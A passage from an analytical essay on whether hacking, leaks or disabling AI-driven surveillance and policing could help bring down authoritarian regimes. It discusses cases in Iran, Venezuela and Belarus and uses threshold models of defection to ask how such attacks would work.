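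The regimes in Iran and Venezuela both survived losing their leaders, which is not very surprising. If 45% of leadership changes end a regime, both of two regimes will survive about 30% of the time. Less than a year has passed since either loss, so either regime could still fall. But these events show that attackers with good intelligence can remove a ruler quickly without setting off a mass defection, though the attackers in both cases also needed aircraft, bombs or troops.

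### From a hack to a refused order

Technical subversion could still bring down a regime by encouraging defection. In a model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, each person joins a risky action once enough others have done so. Suppose ten police commanders are deciding whether to refuse an order. One will refuse whatever happens, another will follow if one person has refused, a third if two have, and so on. All ten end up refusing. If the commander who was waiting for one refusal waits for two instead, only the first commander refuses. A leak or a message could therefore have a huge effect or none, depending on a few people whose thresholds nobody knows.

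Exposing officers can make them more or less likely to defect. An officer who has only directed traffic may resign before neighbours see the officer's name on a list. But an officer whom a leaked recording connects to beatings may expect prison if the government falls, and so have more reason to defend it. Rulers also risk punishment if they lose power. Geddes and colleagues found that 27% of dictators who fell to a new autocracy escaped exile, prison and death, compared with 60% of those whose fall led to democracy. In Belarus, exposure led to scattered resignations, but many officers just hid their faces.

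Foreign governments could make defection less dangerous. Peace Science Digest recommends helping defectors escape, because regimes often punish suspected defectors brutally and publicly to deter others. An intelligence service that already reads a regime's messages might learn which officers are wavering, but it would have to risk exposing its source to contact them. There is no public evidence from the cases in Belarus, Iran and Venezuela that anyone did this on a large scale.

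Subversion could also damage the belief that the state sees everything. Anastasopoulos and Lian call that belief the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They draw on the economist Timur Kuran's idea of *preference falsification*, pretending in public to support something one privately opposes. When people see the system fail, they may stop pretending all at once.

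In Iran, the cameras' visible failure to enforce the headscarf rule may have encouraged some of the millions who later protested in all 31 provinces, although they also had many other reasons. The police then massacred protesters, which they could do whether or not anyone believed the cameras worked. Losing the fear of surveillance can lead people to protest, but it does not by itself make soldiers disobey orders.

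Opening communication has the best historical support, though the evidence predates AI policing. Facebook helped Tunisians gather crowds that the police could not stop, but the army had its own reasons for refusing to step in. Soldiers need communication as much as protesters do, because a unit that doesn't know others have refused will think it is alone. Iran's blackout in January 2026 kept most citizens from sharing what they saw, and may also have kept units from learning that others had refused.

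### Stopping the machines

When coercion no longer depends on people who might defect, the alternative is to disable the systems that carry it out. No publicly known attack has brought down a government this way. Attackers have interrupted services at a Belarusian ministry, delayed trains and stopped members of the Basij from withdrawing cash, but police could still arrest people and soldiers could still shoot.

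Iran's forces killed thousands of people during the January blackout, while much of the domestic network was down. This is only a partial test of what happens when a state loses its networks, because the government presumably kept some channels open for itself and at least some of Tehran's cameras were still working. An enemy would have tried to cut those as well. Even so, the massacre shows that the most violent repression depended little on ordinary digital services.

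This could change as automation replaces police. Suppose a city needs the equivalent of 2,000 officers to contain a large protest. A force of 3,000 officers can do it without automation, and so can a force of 1,200 whose cameras, drones and software do the work of another 1,800. If an attacker disables the machines, the automated force is 800 officers short. The hiring figures in *AI-tocracy* suggest that Chinese police departments have taken a small step in this direction, and Iran already uses software to fine women without involving an officer.

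AI enforcement systems mostly replace people who watch, identify and file reports. Disabling them would leave the police less informed but still dangerous. Greitens's research on secret police suggests that they could even become more violent. A government that loses its cameras during an uprising may therefore shoot into the crowd instead of arresting its organisers. Disabling the machines would stop the repression only if machines also did the fighting, and no regime has yet automated that.

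### Restoring the system or calling people back

Even a heavily automated regime could recover. The gap of 800 officers would close within two days if the city's technicians restored the software by then, or in four if the police recalled 200 former officers a day. An attack would succeed only if the opposition used that time to take control of the government. A few days can be enough to decide an uprising, as the Iranian massacres showed, but the attack would have to come during those days. An intelligence service that disabled the system when there was no uprising would reveal its access and give the regime time to repair the weakness.

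A regime can also borrow forces from abroad, though an isolated one could not count on such help. Putin offered Lukashenko police in 2020, Russian troops went to Kazakhstan in 2022, and foreign militias reportedly fought for Iran's government in 2026. Foreign forces are less likely than local officers to know anyone in the crowd, so they may also be less likely to refuse an order.

Recalling former officers is riskier for the ruler. Some of them may resent having lost their jobs to software, and they would return when refusing orders mattered most. Disabling the machines would make the regime depend on human loyalty again. This is probably the most realistic way for a technical attack to help bring down an automated government, but it still relies on defection, because the regime would survive if the recalled officers obeyed.

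The attacker must also want the regime to fall. Foreign intelligence services have the best access, but they may prefer a government they can influence. Before Maduro's capture had led to any transition, a classified CIA report had concluded that members of his own government were best placed to run Venezuela, according to Just Security. Dissidents may share an enemy with a foreign power but want a different outcome.

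Surveillance equipment can also outlast a ruler. Just Security describes a database, partly modelled on China's social credit system, that the Chinese company ZTE built to help Venezuela's government extend its control over the population. After American commandos took Maduro to New York, the people who had governed with him still had that infrastructure.
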